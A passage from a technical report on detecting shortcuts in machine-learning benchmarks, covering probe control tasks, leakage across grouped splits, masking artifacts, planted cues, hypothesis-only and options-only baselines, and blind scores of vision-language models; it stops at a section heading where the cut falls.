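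For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every distinct word a random label from the same set of 45 and used that label wherever the word occurred. The labels follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and recalling its label from training. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
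|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally good at the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo's activations encode grammar and not just the identity of each word.

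Low selectivity does not always mean that the probe did the memorizing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model itself instead of attaching a classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look unselective, although other experiments in the same paper suggested the opposite. According to the paper, the language model's own representations may have helped with the control task. A control score therefore measures how well the whole system can memorize, but it can't be used to tell which part is responsible.

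### The same patient, scene or author in training and test data

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, ran what amounts to a control task with people in place of words. They randomly labeled each of 200 people "Alzheimer's" or "healthy" and applied that label to every slice of the person's brain scan. Three networks scored 94% to 96% when they divided the slices at random between training and test data, but only 49% to 53% when they kept each person's slices together. The labels were meaningless, so the high scores came from recognizing people. An ordinary permutation test would have missed this, because after shuffling labels slice by slice, slices from the same person no longer share a label.

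In the experiments by Yagis and colleagues with real labels, random splitting raised average accuracy by 29 to 55 points, depending on the dataset. Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022) report a similar effect for retinal scans in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*. Accuracy was 90% with a random split and 60% when they split by volume or patient. These experiments used whole images, but corrupted images have the same problem unless the corruption removes whatever identifies the patient, which may be as little as a skull outline or the edge of an X-ray film. In the text-only audit by Brown and colleagues, one model's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0% to 38.8% when all questions about a scene were kept on the same side of the split.

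The remedy is a grouped split, which assigns whole patients or scenes to either training or testing. Copies of an image also need to stay on the same side of the split. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* found that 79% of the test images in a popular brain-tumor collection had a copy in the training data, mostly mirrored or rotated. Grouping by patient lowered accuracy on that collection by 3.3 to 7.8 points. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) points out that a random split of an eye dataset can put one of a patient's eyes in the training data and the other in the test data.

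In text datasets, the recurring element is often the author. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three collections in which a few paid workers had written most of the examples. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy was up to 23 points lower on examples by unseen authors than on a random split of the same size. To check whether those authors had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues held out one prolific author at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that author's examples into the training data. Accuracy on that author's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, so familiarity with the author's style explains much of the difference. They recommend using different authors for training and test data.

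The right grouping depends on the suspected shortcut. If a hospital's scanner marks might reveal the diagnosis, the split should put each patient in only one half but include every hospital in both. Separating the hospitals too would test the model on marks it had never seen, which could hide the shortcut. Brown and colleagues advise reporting scores from both random and grouped splits. The difference indicates how much of the signal is specific to the group.

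### Masks that give away the label

A cow-shaped hole, as noted earlier, reveals the label by its outline, and a mask's size or position can do the same. Writing M for the mask, *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* splits the information in a masked image into three terms:

I(T(x); y) = I(T(x); y | M) + I(M; y) − I(M; y | T(x))

The first term, the quantity of interest, is the information the remaining pixels add once the mask is known. The second is the information the mask reveals by itself. The third is the information the mask adds once the masked image is known. If the filler is a solid black or gray that a network can recognize, the image shows exactly where the mask is, so the third term is zero and everything the mask reveals counts toward the score.

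On CIFAR10, a network given only black-and-white masks, with no pixel values from the images, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. Those masks were unusually informative because they marked the pixels that mattered most to an already trained classifier. A hand-drawn box would probably reveal less, but it can still show the hidden object's size and position.

The most reliable remedy is to cover the same region in every image, which makes I(M; y) zero. The region must then be large enough to cover the largest object, so it also hides more of the background. Setting a minimum box size is a compromise. Bissoto and colleagues used one to hide the diameter of most skin lesions.

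Another remedy is a filler that is harder to spot. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbors, counting direct neighbors twice as much as diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. A network trained to pick out the replaced pixels made almost no mistakes when the filler was a fixed color, but many more with this one. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses the method for the same purpose. The filler makes the mask less visible but doesn't hide it completely, so a model trained only on the masks is a useful check. If that model scores as well as the one trained on masked images, the masked-image score is not evidence that the background contains a shortcut.

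### Scores below chance

A score can also fall well below chance, typically when the training and test data come from different sources. If the training photographs show cows on grass and penguins on snow, but the test photographs show the reverse, a model that relies on the background will be wrong most of the time. *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) reports AUCs of 0.36 and 0.42 for one source of X-rays that was absent from training.

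If the corrupted inputs contain no information about the label, the expected AUC is 0.5 for every model. An AUC clearly below 0.5 on a large test set that is independent of the training data is therefore evidence that the inputs do contain such information. Accuracy clearly below 50% is also evidence of this if the labels are balanced, but not if they are unbalanced. In the X-ray example above, a model that always answered "disease" would have 10% accuracy without using the input.

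It would not be a fair test to reverse the model's answers afterward to turn a low score into a high one. *Predicting malaria outbreaks from sea surface temperature variability* explains that the decision to reverse has to come from the training data. In that study, accuracy on the training data was well above 0.5, so nobody could have known to reverse the predictions before seeing the outcomes.

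In small datasets, the evaluation procedure can push results below chance. Leave-one-out cross-validation trains a separate model for each example, using all the others as training data. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, holding out a positive leaves 49 positives among 99, and holding out a negative leaves 50. When the inputs don't help predict the label, a model tends to predict the average training label, so it gives slightly lower scores to the positives. On purely random data, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, measured an average AUC of 0.23 for logistic regression. The bias can also hide a weak shortcut by lowering the classifier's AUC to 0.5. Their remedy is to drop one random training example with the opposite label to the held-out one, which leaves 49 of each in every round. This returned the AUC on random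 data to about 0.5.

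## Constructed datasets in which the shortcut is known

A permutation test can rule out luck as the explanation for a score, but it can't confirm the conclusion someone draws from the score. Confirming it requires knowing which shortcuts the dataset contains, and nobody knows that for natural data. Researchers therefore build datasets in which they either plant a shortcut or make sure there is none, so that they can check the result of a corrupted-input test against the truth.

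Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, built a very small dataset in which each premise and each hypothesis is a single letter, a or b, and the label is "true" if the letters match. The four possible pairs are equally common, so either letter in the hypothesis goes with "true" half the time. A hypothesis-only model therefore scores 50%, which correctly indicates that the hypothesis contains no shortcut. In a second version, every true pair has an extra letter c in its hypothesis. A hypothesis-only model can now score 100% by looking for c, which correctly reveals the shortcut.

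The warning would have been useful, because when Belinkov and colleagues trained a full-input model on the version with c, it learned to answer "true" only if c was present. On the version without c, it therefore answered "false" every time and was right on half the pairs.

### Cues of adjustable strength

Real shortcuts are rarely as reliable as the letter c. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) added a token (0, 1 or 2) to the start of each hypothesis in MNLI, a successor to SNLI with more varied text. The token matches the label 80% of the time in one version and only 3% of the time in another, where it is mostly useful for ruling out a label. They also trained a model whose only input is the token.

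If the labels are balanced and the mismatched tokens are evenly spread, the best possible scores for such a model follow from the design. With the 80% token, it can score 80%. With the 3% token, it can score 48.5% by avoiding the label shown and picking one of the other two. Chance is 33.3%, so the lead over chance is about three times as large for the 80% token. But the 80% token contains 0.66 bits of information about the label and the 3% token contains 0.42, so the 3% token is a stronger shortcut than its accuracy suggests.

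*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) plants a label word in SNLI, so that a hypothesis might begin "entailment and". The word is the true label with probability p and a random label otherwise. A model that uses only this word can score p + (1 − p)/3, which is 73% for p = 0.6 and 93% for p = 0.9. The paper's corrupted-input model reads the whole hypothesis, to imitate a researcher who suspects that sentence but doesn't know what to look for. This model already scores 61.8% on unaltered SNLI because of naturally occurring cues, so a score would have to exceed 61.8%, not just chance, to be evidence of the planted word.

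He and colleagues do not report the hypothesis-only score for each p, but indirect evidence suggests that the hypothesis-only model found the planted word. They used that model to correct full-input models, which they tested on pairs with random label words. At p = 0.9, ordinary models lost about 20 points, while the corrected ones never lost more than about 5. The correction could hardly have worked so well if the hypothesis-only model had missed the word.

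Random label words suit that purpose, but a corrupted-input test needs the same cue in its training and test data. The same applies to *SynIB* (2026), which uses data with two parts whose XOR determines the label. One part also contains a cue that ranges from absent to dominant during training and is unrelated to the label in the test set. A model given only that part would score 50% on the test set at every cue strength, even if it had learned the cue perfectly. Measuring what it had learned would require held-out examples in which the cue still predicts the label.

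Image datasets with planted cues are also available. For *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothes onto CIFAR10 photographs and trained networks to name the garment. The cue was a colored square in the corner, a type of background or a color cast over the whole image. It matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the pictures, compared with the 10% expected by chance for ten garments. A network retrained on the square alone should score close to 50%, 80% or 95%. The maximum score is lower for backgrounds, because the network first has to recognize them. If it recognized 88.9% of them, the accuracy of Ivan's network on intact CIFAR10 images, it would score about 84% when the match rate was 95%. Dembinsky and colleagues also created images that contain only the cue, but they used them to test networks trained on full pictures, not to train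 new ones.

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, added markers to the public ISIC skin photographs and CheXpert chest X-rays. The marker was either noise across the whole image or a small square in a fixed or random place, and its correlation with the diagnosis ranged from 75% to 100%. Ordinary networks learned the markers readily. When noise always accompanied disease in the X-rays, a network's disease detection rate differed by 100 percentage points between images whose marker agreed with the diagnosis and those whose marker contradicted it. At 75% correlation, the difference was 44.5 points, compared with 13.1 for a network trained on clean X-rays.

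Boland and colleagues aimed to stop full-input networks from learning the markers, so they did not run the corrupted-input test. Their design would suit the test well, because a corruption should preserve some markers and destroy others. For example, masking a skin lesion leaves the noise marker in the rest of the photograph but deletes the randomly placed square marker whenever it lies on the lesion.

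The most direct recovery of a cue with a known cause involves a shortcut created by accident in Who&When Pro, a benchmark of logs from AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks. The label is the step where the agent went wrong. The benchmark's makers created each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, then let the run continue. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step without seeing the others. For an agent called ALFAgent, it picked the faulty step in all 311 runs. Each run has 30 steps, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. The procedure also left a cue that can be used without reading the text. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning is 99.7% accurate.

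### Shortcuts that need both sentences

In all these examples, the cue is visible in the part of the input the model receives. Feng and colleagues built two variants of SNLI to show what happens when the cue is not visible in that part.

For one variant, they made three copies of every pair, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the label word. A pair with the hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" becomes:

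| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Animals are outdoors | Entailment |
| Neutral | Animals are outdoors | Neutral |
| Contradiction | Animals are outdoors | Contradiction |

A full-input model can score 100% by copying the premise. Each hypothesis appears three times with a different label each time, so a hypothesis-only model gets exactly one of the three right and scores 33.3%. Memorizing the training data would not help, because the same limit applies there.

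A premise-only model would find this shortcut immediately, which suggests testing each sentence in turn. The other variant defeats that remedy too. Feng and colleagues add one code word to each sentence, which we can write as A, C or E in the premise and B, D or F in the hypothesis. The two words together determine the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
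| **A in premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and once in every column. Suppose that the three combinations for each label are equally common. The premise word is then A in a third of the pairs with any given label y, and in a third of all pairs, so

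p(y | A) = p(A | y) · p(y) / p(A) = (1/3) · p(y) / (1/3) = p(y)

Seeing A does not change the probability of any label, and the same is true of the other five words. With balanced labels, each word alone provides zero bits of information about the label, while the two together provide all 1.58 bits. This is a three-label version of the XOR distribution of Puli and colleagues. It requires the equal frequencies, because if the pairs used only A+B for entailment, C+F for neutral and E+D for contradiction, either word alone would determine the label.

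Feng and colleagues derive these results from the design and report no trained scores for them. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI with code words would still score above chance because it could use cues in the original hypothesis, but the code word would add nothing to its score. They reduce the dataset to the nine combinations in the table to bring both partial-input baselines down to chance, and use the same nine for training and testing. Reusing training data would normally inflate a score, but here each word appears with all three labels, so a model given only one word gains nothing from memorizing the examples.

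A model given both parts can still miss such a shortcut. Logistic regression, which adds a separate score for each word, would also stay at chance on the nine combinations because neither word alone predicts the label. *SynCo* (2026) reports a similar result for trained networks. On constructed data where the label depends on both parts of the input, a linear classifier given separately computed representations of both parts scored no better than chance.

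A near-chance score rules out only patterns that the model could learn from the part of the input it saw. Recent benchmarks still check one part at a time. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) introduces VAD-R, which tests whether models can recognize that a question about an image has no answer. A probe given only the question had an AUC of 0.48, and one given only the image had an AUC of 0.47. The paper concludes only that the label is hard to predict "under the evaluated unimodal probes". Both probes could miss a pattern that depends on the question and image together, for example if counting questions were unanswerable for indoor scenes and answerable for outdoor ones, and the reverse were true of all other questions.

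### One extra noun in real data

Feng and colleagues then looked for cues of this kind in the real SNLI. They took a hypothesis-only model and gave it one more word, the last noun of the premise. All three models below use BERT:

| What the model sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | 70.1% |
| Hypothesis and last noun of the premise | 74.6% |
| Both sentences | 88.3% |

They report that with the noun added, the model solves 15% of the "hard" examples, those that the hypothesis-only model gets wrong. Adding the noun raises accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%. That gain of 4.5 points is 15% of the 29.9% of the test set that is hard. It also closes a quarter of the 18.2-point gap between the hypothesis-only and full-input models.

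The 4.5 points are a net gain. If the model with the noun missed some pairs that the hypothesis-only model got right, it must have solved more than 15% of the hard pairs. If it lost 2 points this way, for example, it solved 6.5 points' worth of hard pairs, or 22% of them. Some of those pairs may not need the noun, since two training runs of the same hypothesis-only model would also disagree on some answers.

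Sampling error is small, because a test set of 9,824 pairs gives a standard error of about half a point. Differences in training matter more. The hypothesis-only BERT of He and colleagues scored 61.8% on the same dataset, 8 points below the one here, and many more examples would count as hard with that model. The 15% figure for SNLI therefore depends on the models used.

It is less clear whether the noun is an artifact. Feng and colleagues treat it as one because it looks useless to a human reader. In one of their examples, the premise describes a boy "smiling at the camera" and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying." The hypothesis-only model wrongly predicts "entailment". With the word "camera" added to its input, the model correctly predicts "contradiction". The most similar training examples are other pairs in which a child smiles at or holds a camera and the hypothesis mentions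 crying.

The link between cameras and smiling probably depends on the setting, which would make it a nuisance by the definition used here. SNLI's sentences come from photo captions, and people who face a camera in a photo are often smiling. In news reports about a disaster, a mention of a camera would be a poor reason to doubt that a child is crying.

But another of their examples pairs "Little boy playing with his toy train" with "A boy is playing with toys." Here the extra noun is "train", and toy trains are toys in any setting. The noun is legitimate evidence that the hypothesis is true, though not proof, since the premise might have been about a railway. The 4.5 points are therefore probably a mixture of shortcut and semantics, which Feng and colleagues do not separate. A first step would be to test the same model on sentences that do not come from photo captions and see how much of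 the gain remains.

### How common hidden combinations are

Constructed datasets can prove that a shortcut may escape every partial-input baseline, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because their builders choose the frequency. Estimating it requires a search of natural data. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched VQA v2, a large collection of questions about photographs. They listed the words in each question and the objects that a detector found in each image, then looked in the training data for simple rules that predict the answer. For example, if a question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket, the answer is "tennis" in 98% of 667 training examples. The rule fails when a question about one such photo asks about the sports field in the background, which is a soccer field.

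The search produced about 1.12 million rules, and roughly 90% of them need both words and objects. For 92% of examples, the most reliable rule that applies also needs both. These figures show that combined cues are common in at least one natural dataset, but they overstate how many are hidden. There are far more ways to combine words with objects than to use either alone, and many of the rules overlap. A rule that needs both parts may only make a cue from one part more reliable. In a rearranged version of the same data described by Clark and colleagues, "tennis" is the most common training answer to questions that begin with "What sport", so a question-only model would learn part of the racket rule. The code words are an extreme case because each part is useless alone.

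Artificial examples can also make the test look more sensitive than it would be on natural ones. Xu and Gao examined AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes deliberately injected errors with natural mistakes by agents. A classifier that reads one turn at a time located 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. Part of that gap may reflect the tasks, since all the coding failures were injected and most of the natural failures came from other work. Xu and Gao therefore used a single type of task to compare a classifier that reads the words of a turn with one that sees only features such as its position and length. Reading the words raised accuracy on injected errors from 44.6% to 64.2%. On natural errors, the classifier that read the words scored lower than the one that didn't, 58.1% against 63.1%.

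## Language and image-question benchmarks answered from part of the input

In natural language inference, the task behind SNLI and MNLI, the label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes it false, and "neutral" if it does neither. The hypothesis alone should not determine the label. For example, the hypothesis "A man is asleep" follows from the premise "A man is snoring on a bench", contradicts "A man is painting a fence", and may or may not be true given "A man is on a train".

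For SNLI, workers wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels for every premise, so guessing is right about a third of the time. In 2018, two groups found that classifiers given only the hypothesis could be right about twice as often. Gururangan and colleagues used a simple model based on single words and pairs of neighboring words. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where the most common label accounts for 34.3% of examples, and about 53% on MNLI, where the most common label accounts for about 35%. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained a neural network that scored 69.0% on SNLI, 35 points more than always choosing the most common label.

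The cues come from how workers wrote the sentences. An easy way to contradict a photo caption is to deny something in it, so "nobody", "no" and "never" point to contradiction. So does "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity. For entailment, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral hypotheses, they tended to add a reason or a purpose, which made the sentences longer. The median neutral hypothesis has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer.

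The instructions probably contributed too. They included a sample premise about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed hypothesis. Both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most indicative of entailment. But the classifier must be combining many individually rare cues, since none of the five words most indicative of contradiction appears in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions.

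Hypotheses written by language models also contain these cues. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT model trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top features for contradiction.

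Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets, and it beat the majority level on six. It did best relative to earlier work on a dataset about the roles people play in events, where it scored 86.6%, compared with 65.4% for the majority level and 80.6% for the best published model that read both sentences. Some of this accuracy may not come from a shortcut. One hypothesis in that dataset is "The judge was aware of the dismissing", and judges are usually aware of what they dismiss, whatever the premise. Poliak and colleagues accept that answering from knowledge of the world may be justifiable, and object mainly to answers based on statistical irregularities in the data.

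In one dataset about pronouns, the hypothesis repeats the premise with a noun in place of the pronoun, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves". A person can reject that sentence without seeing the premise, but the hypothesis-only network scored 50%, the same as the majority level. It therefore failed to extract information that the hypothesis contained.

Writers can make hypotheses reveal less about the label, but that alone does not produce a useful test. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote examples over three rounds to fool a trained model. In the last two rounds, a model trained on the new hypotheses alone scored 42.6% and 41.5%, while one trained on both sentences scored 43.3% and 43.0%. The hypotheses reveal less than those in SNLI, but adding the premise barely raised the score.

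### Multiple-choice answers without the question

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to pick the correct option in multiple-choice benchmarks without seeing the question. If a benchmark had no training set, they trained the model on half of the test set and scored it on the other half.

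| Benchmark | Content | Chance | Options only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU with ten options | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | Common misconceptions | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest continuation of a text | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | A cleaned subset of HellaSwag | 25% | 93% |
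| MMMU-Pro | College-level questions about images | 10% | 51% |

On MMMU-Pro, the model saw neither the question nor the image.

Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models make questions easier to answer from the options alone. MMLU-Pro's makers used GPT-4 Turbo to add six wrong options to MMLU's four. Ruling out all six and guessing among the rest would raise accuracy only from 10% to 25%, so a model that scores 41% from the options alone must also be finding differences between the correct answer and the original wrong ones. On a replication of MMLU for which a language model wrote every question and option, the options-only score was 61%, compared with 39% on MMLU.

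Without training, the same model scored much lower, reaching 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted with the options alone. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag selected to reduce its flaws, and prompted models are worse at guessing the correct endings from the options on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. After training, however, the options-only score was higher on GoldenSwag.

A model can choose correctly from the options alone without using a shortcut. It may know which option is true, if the options are complete statements, or it may infer the missing question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) gives models only the options and tells them to reason step by step, using any strategy. *BenchMarker* (2026) also asks the model to guess the missing question. A second model then judges whether someone who could answer the guessed question could probably answer the real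 one. This helps distinguish inferring the question from other strategies, though the model may not have used its guess to choose its answer.

### Training on the test set

The Test-set Stress-Test (TsT) of Brown and colleagues applies the same idea to questions about images and videos. They wanted benchmark designers to find out, before release, how much a model could learn from the text alone. Most of these benchmarks come without a training set, so TsT trains on the test questions themselves:

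1. Divide the questions at random into k groups, usually five.
2. Fine-tune a text-only language model on the questions, options and correct answers of all but one group.
3. Score it on the group left out. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For numerical questions, it is partial credit for being close.
4. Repeat until every group has been left out once.

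Each question x then has a score s(x) from a model that was not trained on it. Brown and colleagues call s(x) the *bias score*. A high score means that a model can probably answer the question without the image. The benchmark's TsT score is the average of s(x) over all questions.

A high average could simply mean that the language model already knew the answers, so TsT also scores the same model before fine-tuning. Writing s₀(x) for that earlier score, the gain

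Δ(x) = s(x) − s₀(x)

estimates how much the model learned from the other test questions. The full procedure took Brown and colleagues 36 minutes on one GPU for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench, using Qwen2-7B as the language model.

VSI-Bench has questions about counts, sizes, distances and directions in videos of rooms, and CV-Bench has similar questions about single images. Both use questions generated from templates. MMMU has college-level questions in 30 subjects, and MMStar has questions selected because they seemed to require the image. The last column below shows the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, when prompted without the image. It is not directly comparable with the other columns, which average probabilities and partial credit.

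| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After | Gain | GPT-4o without the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0% (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8% |
| VideoMME (general video questions) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not reported |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3% |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the multiple-choice half of VSI-Bench, both about what guessing would give. Fine-tuning raised its score by only 5.4 points on MMStar but by 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions, a difference that an ordinary blind test, which involves no fine-tuning, would not show.

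Keeping each room's questions in the same group lowered the VSI-Bench gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so familiarity with particular rooms explains little of it.

### Prior knowledge and learned patterns

MMMU and VSI-Bench are both partly answerable without the image, but for different reasons. On MMMU, GPT-4o was right more than half the time. Qwen2-7B learned little from the other questions, which left the probability it gave to the correct option about unchanged and raised its accuracy by 5.4 points. This suggests that the correct answers mostly come from what a language model learned before it saw the benchmark. Consistent with this, Brown and colleagues found that in one family of image models, switching to a larger language model raised MMMU scores more than enabling vision did.

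On VSI-Bench, larger language models did not score higher when answering without the visual input. The patterns that help them are in the benchmark itself. For example, the answer to more than half of its counting questions is 2. CV-Bench has similar patterns in its questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. A set of books is the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include one, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of 42.

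A model can learn such patterns without seeing any test questions. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 new questions about other rooms, then fine-tuned an image model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on them. The model's VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. A developer who saw only the score with the video might conclude that the model had become much better at judging space, even though it improved almost as much when given only the text.

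Subtracting s₀(x) does not perfectly separate knowledge from patterns, because fine-tuning can also teach a model the expected answer format. On CV-Bench, many of Qwen2-7B's first answers began with a word instead of an option letter. Brown and colleagues gave these answers the credit expected from a random choice. Marking them wrong would have increased the gain from 13.1 to 18.4 points.

Fine-tuning may also help a model use knowledge it already had. VSI-Bench includes questions about the longest dimension of various objects, and the answers for dishwashers average 90 cm with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm. A simpler version of TsT, which uses a random forest (a collection of decision trees) instead of a language model, scored 61.4% on these questions, mostly by predicting the typical size of each kind of object. A language model's training text probably mentions dishwashers, but the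 model may need examples before it answers with a suitable number.

The dishwasher example also shows that Brown and colleagues use "shortcut" more broadly than this report does, to include any pattern that makes the image unnecessary. The frequency of the answer 2 is a nuisance because it depends on which rooms and objects the benchmark's makers happened to include. The usual size of a dishwasher is not clearly a nuisance, since it is fairly stable from one set of homes to another. A benchmark designer may want to remove both patterns, because a model can use either without looking at the video.

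### Removing the exposed questions

Gururangan and colleagues warned in 2018 that fixing a benchmark by deleting the questions a blind model can answer can create new cues. For example, if we delete every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining hypotheses with that word are all neutral or entailed, so "no" becomes evidence against contradiction.

Brown and colleagues tried deletion on VSI-Bench. They wrote filters for each type of question, based on statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind, and removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. They then compared the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on the original and pruned versions:

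| Version | With the video | Without the video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Pruned | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Deleting the most predictable questions almost guarantees a lower blind score, so the change in the difference between the full-input and blind scores is more informative. Brown and colleagues also repeated the deletion ten times with the same number of randomly chosen questions. The difference stayed at 12.4 points on average, which shows that the widening depends on which questions were removed, not just how many.

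The result varies by model. The difference grew from 19.2 to 26.0 points for Cambrian-S, a video model for spatial reasoning, but barely changed for most models with low blind scores on the original benchmark. An automatic version of the procedure repeatedly deletes the questions with the highest s(x) within each type, then recomputes the scores. This version widened the difference to between 14.1 and 14.7 points for LLaVA-Video-7B.

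Pruning also changed what the benchmark measures. The filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues did not rerun TsT after pruning, so the pruned version may contain new patterns. The choice of blind model also affects which questions are removed. The language model and the random forest agreed on only 68 of the 1,132 questions that at least one of them selected for deletion.

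On MMMU, where the blind model had learned little, deleting the 100 questions with the largest gains had no clear effect on the difference between scores with and without the image. The difference rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points, which is within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 that 1,000 random deletions produced.

### Blind scores of recent models

Several 2026 papers prompt leading models with image questions but leave out the image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. For three of the models, the paper also gives counts of correct blind answers on three of the benchmarks, from which we can calculate the blind accuracies below:

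| Benchmark | Chance | GPT-5.1 without / with images | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 25% | 48% / 76% | 50% / 68% | 45% / 81% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 44% / 66% | 49% / 66% | 38% / 78% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 44% / 62% | 45% / 64% | 32% / 69% |

All nine blind scores are above chance. MMMU-Pro was filtered to remove questions that text-only language models could answer, yet these models answer nearly half of the remaining questions without the image.

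The figure of 70% to 80% is harder to interpret because it includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses without the image and scores 70% with it "keeps" 71% of its accuracy. Subtracting chance from both scores better shows what the text contributes. GPT-5.1 scores 51 points above chance on MMMU-Pro with images and 23 without them, so it keeps 45% of its lead over guessing. The counts also conflict with the paper's claim that the score without images was always larger than the accuracy added by images. Gemini 3 Pro scores 32% on MicroVQA without images, and images add 37 points.

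A prompted blind score depends on the wording of the prompt. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks in the table when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they left out the image without comment. When the prompt didn't mention the missing image, models often described an image that did not exist. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, possibly because the model had seen some of the questions in training.

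Models may also decline to answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five models on 4,751 questions with and without images. GPT-5.5 returned an empty response to 79% of the questions when the images were withheld, so a low blind score could reflect reluctance to answer more than a lack of clues. Images added from 1.2 points of accuracy on MedXpertQA-MM to 77.3 points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents. The counts in *Mirage* imply a larger gain on MedXpertQA-MM, of 17 to 40 points. The two papers tested different models, and *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* limited most answers to 128 tokens, while *Mirage* allowed long reasoning. A small gain from images may therefore mean that the models used them poorly, not that the questions didn't require them.

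Models do not always score high without the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored between 1% and 9% this way on a benchmark that controls how questions are phrased.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a corrupted-input model, which avoids the problems with prompts and refusals. They fine-tuned a text-only language model with three billion parameters on 100,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA dataset, with all the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading image model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions and options must therefore contain a lot of information about the answers, though the image models cannot have fully used it, since they scored lower.

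### What a score near chance certifies

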